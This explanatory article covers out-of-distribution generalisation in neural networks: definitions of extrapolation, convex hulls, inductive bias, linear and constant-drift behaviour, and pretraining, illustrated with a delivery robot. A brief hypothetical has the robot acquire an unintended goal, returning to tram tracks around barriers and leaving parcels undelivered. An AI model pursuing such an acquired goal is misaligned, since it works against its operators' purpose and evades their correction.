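# AI systems beyond their training data: unanticipated predictions, new goals and out-of-distribution generalisation

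## What it means for an AI system to go beyond its training data

Machine learning systems learn their behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. People then use these systems in situations far more varied than the examples. Researchers call performance on inputs unlike the training examples *out-of-distribution generalisation*. The subject includes ordinary errors, such as an image classifier that misses a cow because the cow is standing on a beach. It also includes more disputed cases, in which a system does something its makers never expected or seems to pursue a goal that nobody gave it.

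Suppose a company trains a delivery robot on a year of recorded trips through one dry city, then sends it to work in a snowy city that appears nowhere in the recordings. The robot will do something there, but whether its behaviour can be new, and in what sense, depends on how training changed the robot.

### Training and fixed weights

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes training as fitting a function. The function takes an input (for the robot, a camera image and a destination) and returns an output (a steering angle and a speed). Its shape depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights, and large systems have billions of them. Developers supply pairs of inputs and desired outputs, and a training algorithm changes the weights to bring the function's outputs closer to the desired ones. The developers then try the function on test data,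 which are pairs they kept out of training, to see whether it has captured regularities or only stored the examples.

A trained neural network, which is a function built from layers of simple operations, gives an output for every possible input. Many of these networks use a component that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. As Freeborn explains, such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region the output follows a linear formula, f(x) = Ax + b, with its own A and b. The regions cover the whole space, and the outermost ones extend infinitely. A network that steers a car therefore outputs a steering angle for a snowdrift as well as for a dry kerb, and nothing in the formula indicates whether an input resembles the training examples.

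When training ends, a model's weights stop changing. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) describes this as the normal condition of AI agents in use, since developers rarely, if ever, update the weights after release. A robot that gets stuck on a staircase on Monday is as likely to get stuck there on Tuesday. But a model with fixed weights can still behave differently when its input changes. Tablan and colleagues, whose company makes a memory system for agents, let the model Claude Sonnet 5 consult written lessons that it had recorded from corrections after failed attempts. Its success rate on a banking customer-service test rose from 24.8% to 39.7% without any change to its weights.

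Changing a model's weights later requires more training, which can damage what it had already learned. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model from the Qwen3 family on twenty invented facts, one after another. When they trained each fact as a repeated statement, the final model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts. With 24 varied examples per fact, it correctly answered 46%. But weights can hold information that a model's answers don't show. When the repeated-statement model failed every question about a fact, the sentence stating that fact still kept a median of 69% of the increase in likelihood it had gained from training.

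### Distribution and support

The *training distribution* is the range of inputs, with their frequencies, from which the training examples came. In the robot's first city, perhaps 95% of street scenes are dry, 5% are wet and none are snowy. The *support* of a distribution is the set of inputs that could occur under it. Here it includes wet streets, although they are rare, but not snowy ones. It also includes scenes that could have occurred in the first city but did not come up during the year of recording. Developers cannot observe the support directly, so they have to rely on the examples and their judgement about what else might have turned up.

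An input is *out of distribution* when it comes from a different distribution than the training examples. *Learning to Extrapolate* (Netanyahu, Gupta et al., 2023) distinguishes several ways this can happen. In the mildest, the new distribution has the same support as the old one, and only the frequencies differ. If 60% of scenes in another city are wet, wet scenes are twelve times as common as in training, and dry ones are rarer. As long as the right answer to each scene stays the same, the robot's average error can grow at most twelvefold, because no kind of scene has become more than twelve times as common. No such bound exists for snow. Its frequency in training was zero, so a network could be arbitrarily bad at handling it without increasing its average error on the training distribution.

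A new combination of familiar parts falls between these cases. Suppose the robot has driven at night on level streets and by day on hills, but never on a hill at night. That combination is outside the support, although night and hills are each inside it. Netanyahu and colleagues prove that a model can predict well for such combinations if the problem has a suitably simple structure and the training examples cover enough of the other pairings. They use this result to handle some inputs that look entirely unfamiliar, by rewriting each one as a familiar example plus a familiar difference.

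### Three definitions of extrapolation

People often say that neural networks interpolate well and extrapolate badly. This claim is hard to assess because "extrapolate" has at least three meanings in the literature. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) even reports finding no existing definition of extrapolation in machine learning.

The geometric definition uses the *convex hull* of the examples. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. In general, it is the set of all weighted averages of the examples, with non-negative weights that add up to one. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation as what a model does when a new input is inside this hull or on its edge, and extrapolation as what it does otherwise.

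Another definition of extrapolation is prediction for inputs outside the support of the training distribution, meaning inputs that the distribution could not have produced. Netanyahu and colleagues use this definition, as does *Towards Understanding Extrapolation* (Kong, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

In the loosest usage, an AI system goes beyond its training data whenever its input departs from the training distribution. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) describes a model as interpolating when the input resembles the training set, and treats detecting out-of-distribution inputs as detecting extrapolation. *Can machines learn density functionals?* (2025), a review of machine learning in quantum chemistry, instead places any system for which the model turns out to be accurate in the "domain of interpolation". This makes the rule that models fail when they extrapolate true by definition,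 so an engineer cannot use it to predict when a model will fail.

The definitions differ even on ordinary cases. If every parcel in training weighed either 1 kg or 10 kg, the weight of a 5 kg parcel is inside the hull but outside the support. A new photograph of a dry street in the first city is inside the support but almost certainly outside the hull. The support definition comes closest to what people want to know about the robot in the snow, so "extrapolation" means going outside the support unless another definition is named.

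### Why the convex hull says so little

The dimension of an input is the number of values it contains, so a small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions. Balestriero and colleagues argue that a new input with more than about 100 dimensions almost never falls inside the hull of any dataset of realistic size. They cut or shrank images from three standard collections to various sizes and counted how many test images lay inside the hull of the training images. The share inside the hull fell exponentially as the number of dimensions grew, and became negligible long before the images reached full size.

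Most test images also fall outside the hull in a network's internal representation, which is tidier than raw pixels, once enough of the representation's numbers are included. The same study used a network trained on ImageNet, a collection with about a million training images. With 10 numbers chosen at random from the 512 in the representation, 90% of the test images fell inside the hull. The figure was 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

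Suppose each input is a list of 1,000 independent measurements, and there are 1,000 training examples. On any single measurement, the next input has a 2 in 1,001 chance of setting a new high or low, so the chance of at least one record is about 86%. One record is enough to put the input outside the hull of the examples. The hull is also much smaller than the box bounded by the highest and lowest values, so the true chance of falling outside it is even higher. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* makes the same point geometrically, since high-dimensional shapes have most of their volume near the boundary. In a ball of 100 dimensions, the outermost 5% of the radius contains over 99% of the volume.

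Making up for this takes an enormous number of examples. *Random Volumes in d-dimensional Polytopes* (Frieze, Pegden and Tkocz, 2020) gives the known thresholds for points drawn uniformly at random from simple shapes. In a d-dimensional cube, the hull fills almost none of the volume until the number of points passes roughly 2.14 to the power d. For a ball, the threshold is about d to the power d/2. At 100 dimensions, that is around 10³³ points for the cube and 10¹⁰⁰ for the ball. Balestriero and colleagues quote a far lower threshold for the ball, about 2 to the power d/2, divided by d, but it comes from a theorem about an easier event, that some point in the sample lies inside the hull of the others. Correcting the threshold strengthens their case, because it raises the number of examples needed.

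If nearly every input is outside the hull, being outside cannot explain failure. The robot's next photograph of a familiar street and its first photograph of a snowdrift are both outside, but only the snowdrift should worry its operators. Balestriero and colleagues themselves conclude that the hull is a poor guide to how well a model will do. Their title could be read as claiming that networks have shown they can handle the unknown, but their argument does not support that. It is easy to confuse being outside the hull with being unfamiliar. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) uses the observation that most test points lie outside the hull to argue for methods that predict outside the support, although a test point from the training distribution is inside the support by definition.

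An input's distance from the training data may matter more than whether it lies inside or outside the data's convex hull. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) found that the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, lie outside the hull, but only by about 27% of its diameter. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that a model may predict better just outside the hull, near known examples, than inside it where examples are sparse. According to the same paper, points outside should still be harder to predict in most practical settings, which seems fair for inputs with few dimensions, such as a parcel's weight and size.

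François Chollet, an AI researcher, proposes asking whether a new input lies between examples *along the manifold*, the thin, curved surface that real photographs occupy within the space of all possible pixel values. Freeborn thinks both sides are probably right, because most predictions fall outside the hull but between examples on the manifold, and networks are likely to perform poorly beyond the manifold. It is less settled how poorly they perform there. *Into the danger zone* (2026) cites a growing body of work in scientific computing in which trained networks stay accurate much further out than the pessimistic guarantees imply. It also derives conditions under which high dimension even helps, because the function being learned varies more and more smoothly in its later coordinates.

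### Two kinds of shift, and inductive bias

The kind of difference between two cities matters, as well as its size. In a *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes while the right answer to each input stays the same. For example, snow on the pavement changes how scenes look, but the robot should still stop for a pedestrian ahead. In a *concept shift*, the right answer to the same input changes. Suppose red paint marks lanes closed to robots in the first city and robot lanes in the second. A camera image from the second city may be identical to one in the training set, and so well inside the hull and the support, but the learned response is now wrong. Extrapolation cannot fix this, because the image doesn't show which city's rule applies.

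Even under a pure covariate shift, success depends on which features of the input the system relies on. The classifier that had learned to identify cows by the grass failed on the cow on the beach. Kong and colleagues give conditions under which a model could get such cases right. If the change affects only a limited part of the image and is irrelevant to the label, a cow can still be identified against any background, even the surface of the moon. If the change alters every pixel, as a new camera angle does, the model can handle only a moderate change. They note that without some assumption of this sort, the problem has no determinate answer.

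The examples do not supply that assumption, since many rules can agree on all the training data and differ outside it. A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever makes it prefer one of those rules over another. Freeborn recounts an experiment in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus trained a small network to return whatever number it received, using only even numbers. It worked on other even numbers nearby but gave nonsense for odd ones. A person shown the same examples would guess the intended rule at once, but the network's bias favoured some other rule that fitted them equally well.

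Bias can come from the network's architecture, the training algorithm, or the format of the data. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) gave TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data, points from one stretch of a sine wave and had it predict the next stretch. The error was 226.2% when the input was the plain position, and 0.1% when the input was the sine and cosine of the position, with the same frozen weights. The second format maps later positions onto the same circle as earlier ones, so inputs from outside the training range get values close to those inside it. Whether an input counts as "outside" therefore depends partly on how it is encoded.

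### Three questions, and three senses of "unanticipated"

The question of whether an AI system can go beyond its training data combines several questions. One is whether it can give an unanticipated *prediction*. For example, the robot estimates that it needs nine metres to stop on ice, a figure that appears in no recorded trip. Someone can measure the actual stopping distance to check the estimate.

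The robot could show unanticipated *behaviour*. For example, if the second city clears its tram tracks before its pavements, the robot might start driving along the tracks. This pattern would be surprising even if each steering command were unremarkable.

The robot might also acquire a new *goal*. Suppose it returns to the tracks from wherever its operators set it down, finds its way around barriers, and stays there with the parcels undelivered. People will then say that it wants to be on the tracks, although there is no agreement on what would make that true. One afternoon on the tracks would not be enough evidence. It would also matter when the tendency arose, because if the weights have not changed since the first city, the snow may have revealed a disposition that training had already produced.

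"Unanticipated" is also ambiguous. It can mean *absent from the data*, as the nine-metre stop is, or *not foreseen by the developers*, and a behaviour can be one without the other. The company may have expected snow and tested for it on a closed track, so that the robot's conduct there surprises no one although no training example contains it. Or the recordings may include couriers cutting across a hospital forecourt, which nobody at the company noticed until the robot started doing it too. A developer's surprise is therefore weak evidence that a system has gone beyond its training data.

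The strongest sense is *not foreseeable in principle*, which is much harder to establish. With fixed weights and no added randomness, the input determines the output, so anyone with a copy of the weights can work it out by running the model. The stream of inputs is hard to predict because it depends on which streets the robot will meet, in what weather, and how each turn it takes changes what its camera sees next.

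## What decides a model's predictions outside its data

An engineer with a copy of the robot's weights can compute what it will do in snow, but this doesn't explain why training produced those weights. Other weights would fit the recordings from the dry city equally well but steer the robot differently in snow, so the inductive bias determines which weights training produces.

### Two curves that agree on the data

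Aguilar and colleagues show the problem with a sine wave. Suppose someone records the value of sin(x) at many points between −π and π, which is one full wave. The following polynomial fits the recordings almost perfectly:

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120 − x⁷/5040 + x⁹/362880

The sine's degree-9 Taylor polynomial at x = 0 has the same value and first nine derivatives as the sine at that point. Further out, the two curves diverge quickly because the sine stays between −1 and 1 while the polynomial's x⁹ term grows without limit.

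| x | sin(x) | Polynomial | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| π/2 | 1 | 1.000004 | 0.000004 |
| π | 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 4 | −0.757 | −0.662 | 0.095 |
| 2π | 0 | 11.9 | 11.9 |
| 3π | 0 | 796 | 796 |

The recordings between −π and π don't show that the sine is the right way to continue. Both curves are smooth and have short formulas. Most people would choose the sine because they have seen waves before, but that knowledge comes from outside the recordings. There are also infinitely many other candidates, including a curve that follows the sine exactly up to π and stays at zero from then on. No measurement inside the range, however precise, could rule that curve out.

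### What measurements can settle

Real measurements contain noise, which makes the choice harder still. Proposition 1 in the same paper puts a limit on how well anyone can do. Let P₁ and P₂ be two candidate rules, and let ε be the root-mean-square difference between them over the training range. Someone takes n measurements in that range, each with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. A test is any procedure that looks at the measurements and names one of the two rules. Every test has a case in which it does worse, either when P₁ is true or when P₂ is. In that case, its probability of being right is at most

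Φ(√n · ε / 2σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. If √n · ε is small compared with σ, this is close to one half, and the test is hardly better than tossing a coin. The limit applies to the usual ways of choosing a model, such as comparing training errors or cross-validation (repeatedly holding back part of the data and scoring the model on it), since they use only data from the training range.

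For a given set of inputs, each rule predicts a list of n values, and noise scatters the measurements around the true list. The best possible test picks the list nearer to the measurements, so it errs when noise moves them past the halfway point between the lists. The lists are typically √n · ε apart, which is why √n · ε appears in the bound.

For the sine and the polynomial, ε is about 0.0016. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, no test can pick the right curve more than 54.5% of the time from 200 measurements, and a 95% success rate would take at least about 42,000. At x = 4, just past the boundary, the curves differ by 0.095, so with the same noise the best test would need only twelve measurements there to be right 95% of the time.

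Aguilar and colleagues also work out how far past the boundary one has to go. If the candidates separate by at least r for every unit beyond it, a strip of width √3 · ε/r guarantees a root-mean-square difference at least as large as the one inside the range. They tested this on sine data with four candidate sets of input features. Cross-validation inside the range picked the periodic features in 81.3% of 300 trials, and in the rest it picked polynomials of degree 7 or 9. Scoring the candidates on data from just outside the range picked the periodic features every time.

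This helps only if someone can collect data past the boundary and the right candidate is on the list. It also only moves the boundary. Measurements at x = 4 can distinguish the sine from the polynomial of degree 9, but the Taylor polynomial of degree 21 stays very close to the sine beyond 2π.

The proposition's bound is uninformative when the data have no noise, as in the paper's main sine experiments. Someone who knew that the answer was one of two given curves could then identify it from a single exact measurement near π. Ordinary training, however, does not start with only two candidate curves. The bound also cannot explain cross-validation's mistakes, because the noise was too low in the setting where they occurred.

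The result also differs from the better-known "no free lunch" theorems, which imply that no learning method beats any other on unseen inputs when averaged over every possible way of labelling the inputs. If the true rule is assumed to be smooth, some methods can do better than others. But that assumption doesn't help a method choose between the sine and the polynomial, because both are smooth.

### The same network with different inputs

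The choice of inputs can supply the assumption that decides a model's predictions outside its training data. Aguilar and colleagues trained the same network design twice to learn the sine function. The network given x as input had an error of 0.3% inside the training range and 155.9% outside it, between π and 3π, relative to the average size of the true values. The network given sin(x) and cos(x) instead had an error of 0.3% in both ranges.

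This is the same effect as in TabPFN, whose frozen weights predicted the sine well once its inputs were periodic. For TimesFM, a pretrained model that forecasts time series, periodic inputs also cut the error outside the range from 8.9% to 1.0%.

Giving a network sin(x) so that it can predict sin(x) is in a sense cheating, because these features contain the assumption that the pattern repeats every 2π. If the polynomial had been the true rule, the predictions of the network with periodic features would have been off by 99.8%. TimesFM's predictions seem to rest on a similar assumption. When given data from the polynomial, the model still continued with something close to a sine and was also off by 99.8%.

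In these experiments, a model needs the right features to predict well outside its data, but they are not enough. Kepler's third law gives a planet's orbital period from the size of its orbit and the mass of its star. The researchers trained models on 1,881 known planets that orbit within half the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and tested them on 481 planets further out. A neural network given the raw quantities was off by 79.0%. In logarithms the law becomes a straight line, and a linear regression on the logarithms was off by only 3.8%. It estimated the law's two exponents as 1.493 and −0.493, close to the true values of 1.5 and −0.5. But a neural network given the same logarithms was still off by 60.9%, because its predictions did not follow the straight line beyond its data.

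The examples also have to cover the transformed inputs well enough. On a test problem with d periodic inputs, a model with exactly the right features needed roughly 4 to the power d examples, or about 65,000 for eight inputs. Nearly right features can also mislead. When the assumed frequency was 10% too low, the average error was slightly smaller inside the training range than with the correct features, but about thirty times larger outside it. When only some of four linked inputs had correct features, predictions were worse than with no special features.

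In one of the experiments, an image network learned to detect tumours in tissue slides from three hospitals. On new slides from those hospitals, its chance of ranking a random tumour image above a random normal one was 99.8%, but at another hospital, which stained its slides differently, this fell to 75.4%. Recolouring every slide to a common standard raised it to 98.4%. A cruder method, which standardised the colour channels of each image separately and used no knowledge of stains, did just as well, at 98.7%. An arbitrary recolouring, the same for every image, lowered the figure to 63.1%, so the improvement depended on adapting each image's colours suitably.

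### Straight lines beyond the data

If nobody supplies an assumption about inputs outside the data, the network's design and training determine its predictions there, partly by chance. In *Bayes' Power for Explaining In-Context Learning Generalizations*, Müller, Hollmann and Hutter (2024) trained 100 small networks, differing only in their random seeds, to output 0 for the input 0 and 1 for the input 1. All of them learned the two examples, but their outputs for inputs between 0 and 1 varied widely. Adding a little noise to the training inputs made these outputs much more alike.

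Each training step changes the weights to correct the model's output on some examples, which also shifts its output for every other input. A formula by Pedro Domingos adds up these shifts, and *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) extends it to training on random batches of examples. The final output for an input x is the output before training plus a contribution from each training example. The size of a contribution depends on the model's error on that example during training, and on how strongly weight changes that affect the output for the example also affect the output for x. Two inputs can be closely linked in this way even if they look nothing alike. The robot's response to a snowdrift therefore combines its response before training with the effects of corrections it received on dry and wet streets.

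In ReLU networks, the kind that turns negative numbers into zero and divides the inputs into linear regions, the blend has a simple shape. Far enough out, they must become linear. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved that they do so at a definite rate. Take any direction v from the origin and travel a distance t along it to the point x₀ = tv. For any further step h, as t grows,

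f(x₀ + hv) − f(x₀) → β · h

where β is a constant that depends on the direction and the training data. To bring the network's slope within a margin δ of β, t needs to be of the order of 1/δ. The proof covers an idealised network with two layers, infinitely many units and infinitely small training steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the predictions became almost perfectly straight just outside the training range.

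Suppose we approximate x² by joining its exact values at the whole numbers from −3 to 3 with straight lines. Within this range, the error is never more than 0.25, which it reaches halfway between neighbouring points. The last line runs from (2, 4) to (3, 9), so its formula is 5x − 6. Extended to x = 10, it predicts 44, but the true value is 100. At x = 100, it predicts 494, but the true value is 10,000.

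More data from the same range barely improves the prediction at x = 10. With a point every 0.1, the largest error inside the range falls a hundredfold, to 0.0025, but the last piece becomes 5.9x − 8.7, which predicts 50.3 at x = 10. Adding more points never raises that prediction above 51. Braking distance grows roughly with the square of speed, so a robot that extrapolated in this way would badly underestimate its stopping distance at speeds well above any in its recordings.

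Networks built from other components fail differently. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained three networks to predict x² using values of x between −3 and 3. One used sigmoid units, whose output levels off at both ends, and its predictions levelled off at about 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Another used GELU units, which are standard in language models. A single GELU unit's output grows on only one side, but the trained network contained units facing both ways, so its predictions grew on both sides. At x = 200 and x = −200 it predicted between 1,100 and 1,200, while the correct value is 40,000.

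Straight-line continuation is correct if the true rule is also a straight line and the network has learned the right slope in every direction. Xu and colleagues prove that the network will learn these slopes, given enough examples, as long as the training data extend in all directions from the origin. More exactly, the support of the training data must contain a connected set, such as a cube around the origin, that includes some positive multiple of every non-zero input. If every street in the robot's recordings ran uphill, the data would include no downhill directions, and the theorem would not guarantee correct predictions for them. In the experiments, errors on linear rules were much larger when the training data left out some directions.

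This narrow result helps explain why networks sometimes succeed on non-linear problems. One can find the shortest distance to a town by taking the best known distance to each neighbouring town, adding the length of the road from there, and keeping the smallest total. Repeating this across the map gives all the shortest distances. The only non-linear step is taking the minimum. Xu and colleagues compared networks that had this step built in with networks that had to learn it. In the first kind, as with the periodic features, a person had supplied the part that the network could not have extrapolated, so the network needed to learn only the addition, which is linear. These networks worked far better on maps and road lengths unlike those in training.

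### Drift towards a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found a different pattern for photographs and text. As inputs become less like the training data, predictions often move towards one fixed answer. This is usually close to what they call the *optimal constant solution*, the single answer that would give the lowest average training error if the network had to ignore its input. For a network that minimises squared error, this is the average of the training labels. For a classifier, it is the list of class frequencies, so a network trained on ten equally common classes would move towards a probability of 10% for each.

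They tested this on eight datasets of images and text, with shifts such as added noise or sketches in place of photographs. To measure how far each test set was from the training data, they trained a small model to tell the two apart. The more easily it could do so, the closer the main network's predictions came to the constant. The pattern held for three measures of training error and for both convolutional networks and transformers, the two main designs for images and text. Some of the networks also predicted how uncertain their answers were, and this uncertainty rose as the inputs moved further from the training data. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that all of a network's outputs shrink towards zero.

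The proposed explanation is that, during training, the network's layers adapt to patterns common in the training data. An unfamiliar image matches those patterns less well, so its signal weakens from layer to layer, leaving the contribution of the biases, the constants that each layer adds whatever the input. Kang and colleagues found that the output produced by these constants alone was close to the optimal constant solution. They measured both effects in trained networks and proved versions of them for simplified networks.

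Whether this fallback is cautious depends on the training objective, which a designer can choose. In one test, a system earned 1 point for a correct label, lost 4 points for a wrong one, and got 0 for declining to answer. Some networks learned to predict the points for each option. With ten classes, always guessing the same label earns 0.1 × 1 − 0.9 × 4 = −3.5 points on average, so the constant solution favours declining. These networks declined more often as the images became noisier. Ordinary classifiers almost never declined, because declining was never the right answer in their training.

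The pattern has exceptions, such as images deliberately altered to fool the network. Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet specify when or how far a network will revert to the constant.

### When each picture applies

Rocha and colleagues argue that both findings are correct in their own settings, even though predictions grow without limit in one and level off in the other. A network that outputs an unrestricted number, has few inputs and contains no normalisation will tend to continue in a straight line. A classifier cannot do this because its outputs are probabilities that add up to one.

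Most image and language networks include normalisation, a step that rescales the numbers inside the network to a standard size. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that in infinitely wide networks without normalisation, the average prediction over random starting weights grows without limit for some training sets. Adding a single *layer norm*, a common form of normalisation, keeps that average within a fixed bound for every input, whatever the training set. In small experiments on a sine, a straight line and a quadratic, the predictions of ordinary ReLU networks continued the local trend at the edge of the data, while those of networks with a layer norm soon levelled off.

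Bounding a network's output prevents absurd predictions but does not make the remaining ones right. It even rules out the one success that Xu and colleagues guarantee, because a network with bounded output cannot follow a straight line indefinitely. The bound also depends on training. Ziomek and colleagues show that a network with a layer norm can have other weights that fit the data equally well but give unbounded predictions, and that gradient descent, the usual training method, avoids those weights.

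The way in which an input is unusual also matters. The straight-line theorem concerns inputs that keep growing in a fixed direction, such as ever higher speeds. A noisy photograph or a sketch has different content, but its pixel values stay within the normal range. The same network can respond differently to these two kinds of input. The theoretical part of Kang and colleagues' paper mostly uses ReLU networks without biases and inputs of length at most one. Such a network may produce only a weak output for an unfamiliar input, but doubling the input still doubles the output.

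This suggests that the robot could make two kinds of error. A component that estimates braking distance from speed and load, with no normalisation, would probably extrapolate in a straight line, and its estimates would become increasingly wrong. A component that reads camera images would be more likely to drift towards its average answer when the images show snow. Rocha and colleagues consider the second error more dangerous in some respects, because an average answer looks plausible and raises less suspicion. Researchers have to measure case by case whether large trained systems behave this way, and they have done so for weather models, using record-breaking storms.

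### Must a model match the source of its data?

Rocha and colleagues propose, much more generally, that a model generalises outside its training distribution only if its computation is *structurally equivalent* to the process that generated the data. This means that the model's parts and operations correspond to those of the process, and that this correspondence preserves the relations between them for every allowed input. A program that multiplies x by itself is structurally equivalent to squaring, apart from rounding errors, but a chain of straight lines fitted to x² is not, however small its errors, because it matches the curve only where it was fitted to examples.

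This criterion explains successes as well as failures. The function |x|, which removes the minus sign from negative numbers, consists of two straight lines that meet at zero. A ReLU network can represent it exactly, and if the training range includes the corner, the network extrapolates it with almost no error at any distance. The data must still reveal the whole structure. A ReLU network could represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but if the training data includes only three, the network will not produce the other forty-seven. The amount of data or the size of the network alone would not easily explain this pattern.

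A more demanding experiment used the function sin(x² + y²), whose ripples become narrower with distance from the centre. The models were trained on 1,200 points at distances between 1 and 2.2 from the centre and tested at distances up to 4. A network built from sine units fitted the training data between ten and a hundred times better than a ReLU network, but it still failed at the new distances. A program that searched through possible formulas found the exact one, and its predictions at the new distances were correct up to rounding error. Sine was on the program's list of allowed operations, and when the researchers removed it, the search returned a wrong formula.

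Whether the criterion is true depends on what counts as generalising. If a model has to be exactly right at any distance from its data, the criterion is close to true by definition. If it only has to be usefully accurate on some inputs outside the support, the criterion is false. The straight-line fit of x² predicts 9.5 at x = 3.1, where the true value is 9.61. That is an error of about 1%, which would be good enough for many purposes. The predictions get worse with distance, and at x = 4 the line gives 14 instead of 16.

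Rocha and colleagues reply to such cases that their criterion concerns what a model computes, and that a high score on a particular test does not refute it. This makes the claim difficult to test, but they say it is not a theorem and list results that would count against it. One would be a network that is fitted to a rule not made of straight pieces and stays exactly right on inputs chosen to defeat it. Another would be finding that more data or larger networks steadily improve predictions outside the training distribution, on a rule that the network cannot represent exactly.

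The most informative cases are models whose built-in assumptions capture only part of the problem. The network with periodic features had an error of 0.3% outside its training range, and this would not grow with distance, because the features map every x onto the same circle of values. The period was exactly right, and the rest was an ordinary fit. In another experiment by Rocha and colleagues, the true value depended only on the distance from a centre, and a group of networks received only that distance as input. Their error stayed at about 0.05 at new angles but rose to 4.88 at new distances, twice the error of ordinary networks.

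These results support a weaker claim than the original. A model can generalise to new inputs without matching the whole process behind the data if it has the relation that connects those inputs to familiar ones. For a sine that relation is the period, and for the slides from another hospital it was a suitable colour adjustment. Even this holds only if the new inputs contain the same variables as the old ones, and they do not always.

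### Can broad pretraining supply the structure?

In the successes that Rocha and colleagues review, a person built the right structure into the model in advance. They infer that making models larger improves the fitted part but not the exact part. But pretraining on large, varied datasets might supply the necessary structure without anyone choosing it. Xu and colleagues suggested in 2020 that pretrained representations could provide non-linear steps that a network couldn't otherwise extrapolate.

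*Extrapolation by Association* (Cai, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence for this. It studied whether transformers can handle longer problems than those they trained on. A model that learned to add numbers of up to 16 digits failed on longer ones. When it also trained on related tasks with up to 32 digits, such as working out only where the carries occur, it could often add longer numbers. Training on an unrelated task of the same length, copying the first number, did not help. Pretraining on ordinary text also helped. The researchers took versions of a small language model from successive stages of its pretraining and fine-tuned each on addition and on finding paths through mazes. Later versions did better on problems longer than those in the fine-tuning, even though the maze task used symbols the model had never seen.

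An exact rule for addition would work at any length, but in the experiments with related tasks, the improvement usually extended to about the length of the longer task and then faded. The models seem to have learned to handle a wider range of lengths rather than a general rule. The results also varied a great deal with the random starting weights.

Müller and colleagues offer an explanation of how pretraining can produce answers that look new. They trained transformers on many small datasets, so that the models learned to predict the next value from a few examples without any change to their weights. In one experiment, every dataset came from either a level sine wave or a sloping straight line. A model given points from a slightly sloping sine wave continued that wave, although it had never trained on a sloping wave. In theory, the best prediction is an average over all the rules in the training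 data, weighted by how likely each rule is given the examples. An average of sine waves and sloping lines can be a sloping sine wave, and the model's output closely matched this calculation.

The same calculation shows how pretraining can mislead a model. Suppose every coin in its training data came up heads either 30% or 60% of the time, and it is now shown tosses of a fair coin. After a few tosses, its prediction is an average of the two possibilities and is not far from 50%. With more tosses, it becomes increasingly certain of 60%, which is wrong but fits the tosses better than 30% does. TimesFM may be making a similar error when it continues the polynomial as a wave.

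Pretraining also changes which inputs are new to a model. A robot pretrained on videos from thousands of cities would have seen snow, so a snowy street would no longer be outside its training data. This helps the robot's operators, but it is not extrapolation, and the original problem remains for anything the videos left out.

A pretrained model can meet even the strict form of the criterion in another way, by writing a formula or a program and running it. Rocha and colleagues allow a neural network to propose candidates, as long as the program alone produces the final answer. They cite a comparison by Li and colleagues on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which solvers infer a rule from a few examples. Models that wrote and ran programs did better on precise calculations and combinations of several ideas, while models that predicted the answer directly did better on fuzzier visual patterns.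 When a model writes its own programs, nobody has to build the rule for each puzzle into the network by hand.

However, a model can run a program exactly and still have the wrong program. Given measurements of a sine between −π and π, it could write either the sine or the polynomial of degree 9, and both would fit the measurements. If it chose the polynomial, it would make no arithmetic errors in computing the value at 3π, but its answer would be wrong by 796.

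## What happens when a variable is new

The delivery robot's braking component has only two inputs, speed and load. Suppose the recordings from the dry city contain speeds up to 4 metres per second and loads up to 20 kg. If the robot runs down a hill at 6 metres per second, a known variable takes a new value. If all the heavy trips in the recordings were slow, carrying 20 kg at 4 metres per second is a new combination of known values. Ice on the pavement is a new variable, because the component has no input for it.

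New values and new combinations at least reach the network, which then extrapolates well or badly. A new variable does not reach it. The component computes f(speed, load), so its estimate for 3 metres per second and 10 kg is the same on ice as on dry concrete. An engineer could add an input for ice afterwards, but that alone would not help. Training changes the weight on an input in proportion to the input's value, so if the ice reading was 0 in every recording, its weight still has its random starting value. On ice, the estimate would change by a random amount. (Some training methods also shrink every weight a little at each step, in which case the network would more or less ignore the ice.)

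Whether something counts as a new variable depends on the sensors. The camera has the same pixels in both cities, so for a network that reads images, snow is a new combination of pixel values rather than a new variable. Ice that the camera cannot see is a new variable even for that network.

### Describing a variable in words

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. The phrase "pavement temperature: −4 °C" may be new to the model, but training has already adjusted the weights that process its tokens. A new variable described in words is therefore a new combination of known parts.

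*Marginal Response Surface Elicitation for Zero-Label Tabular Learning* (2026) tests how well a language model can classify the rows of a table from a description alone. The researchers gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash a yes-or-no question about the rows, with the name and typical values of each column, but no rows with answers. The model scored each value from −3 to 3 for how strongly that value supported "yes", and rated each column's importance from 0 to 10. A fixed formula then combined the scores for every new row. In a bank's customer data, for example, a phone call of 633 seconds scored 1.70 and one of 206 seconds scored 0.07.

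Across eight public datasets, the resulting predictor ranked a random positive case above a random negative one 74% of the time on average, where guessing gives 50%. Nine methods given four labelled rows averaged between 50% and 63%. The predictor did best on heart disease, at 93%, and worst on crop varieties, at 59%, presumably because the language model's training text contained far more about heart disease. That text may also have discussed the datasets themselves. Although the columns were new to the predictor, the language model already had information about what they meant.

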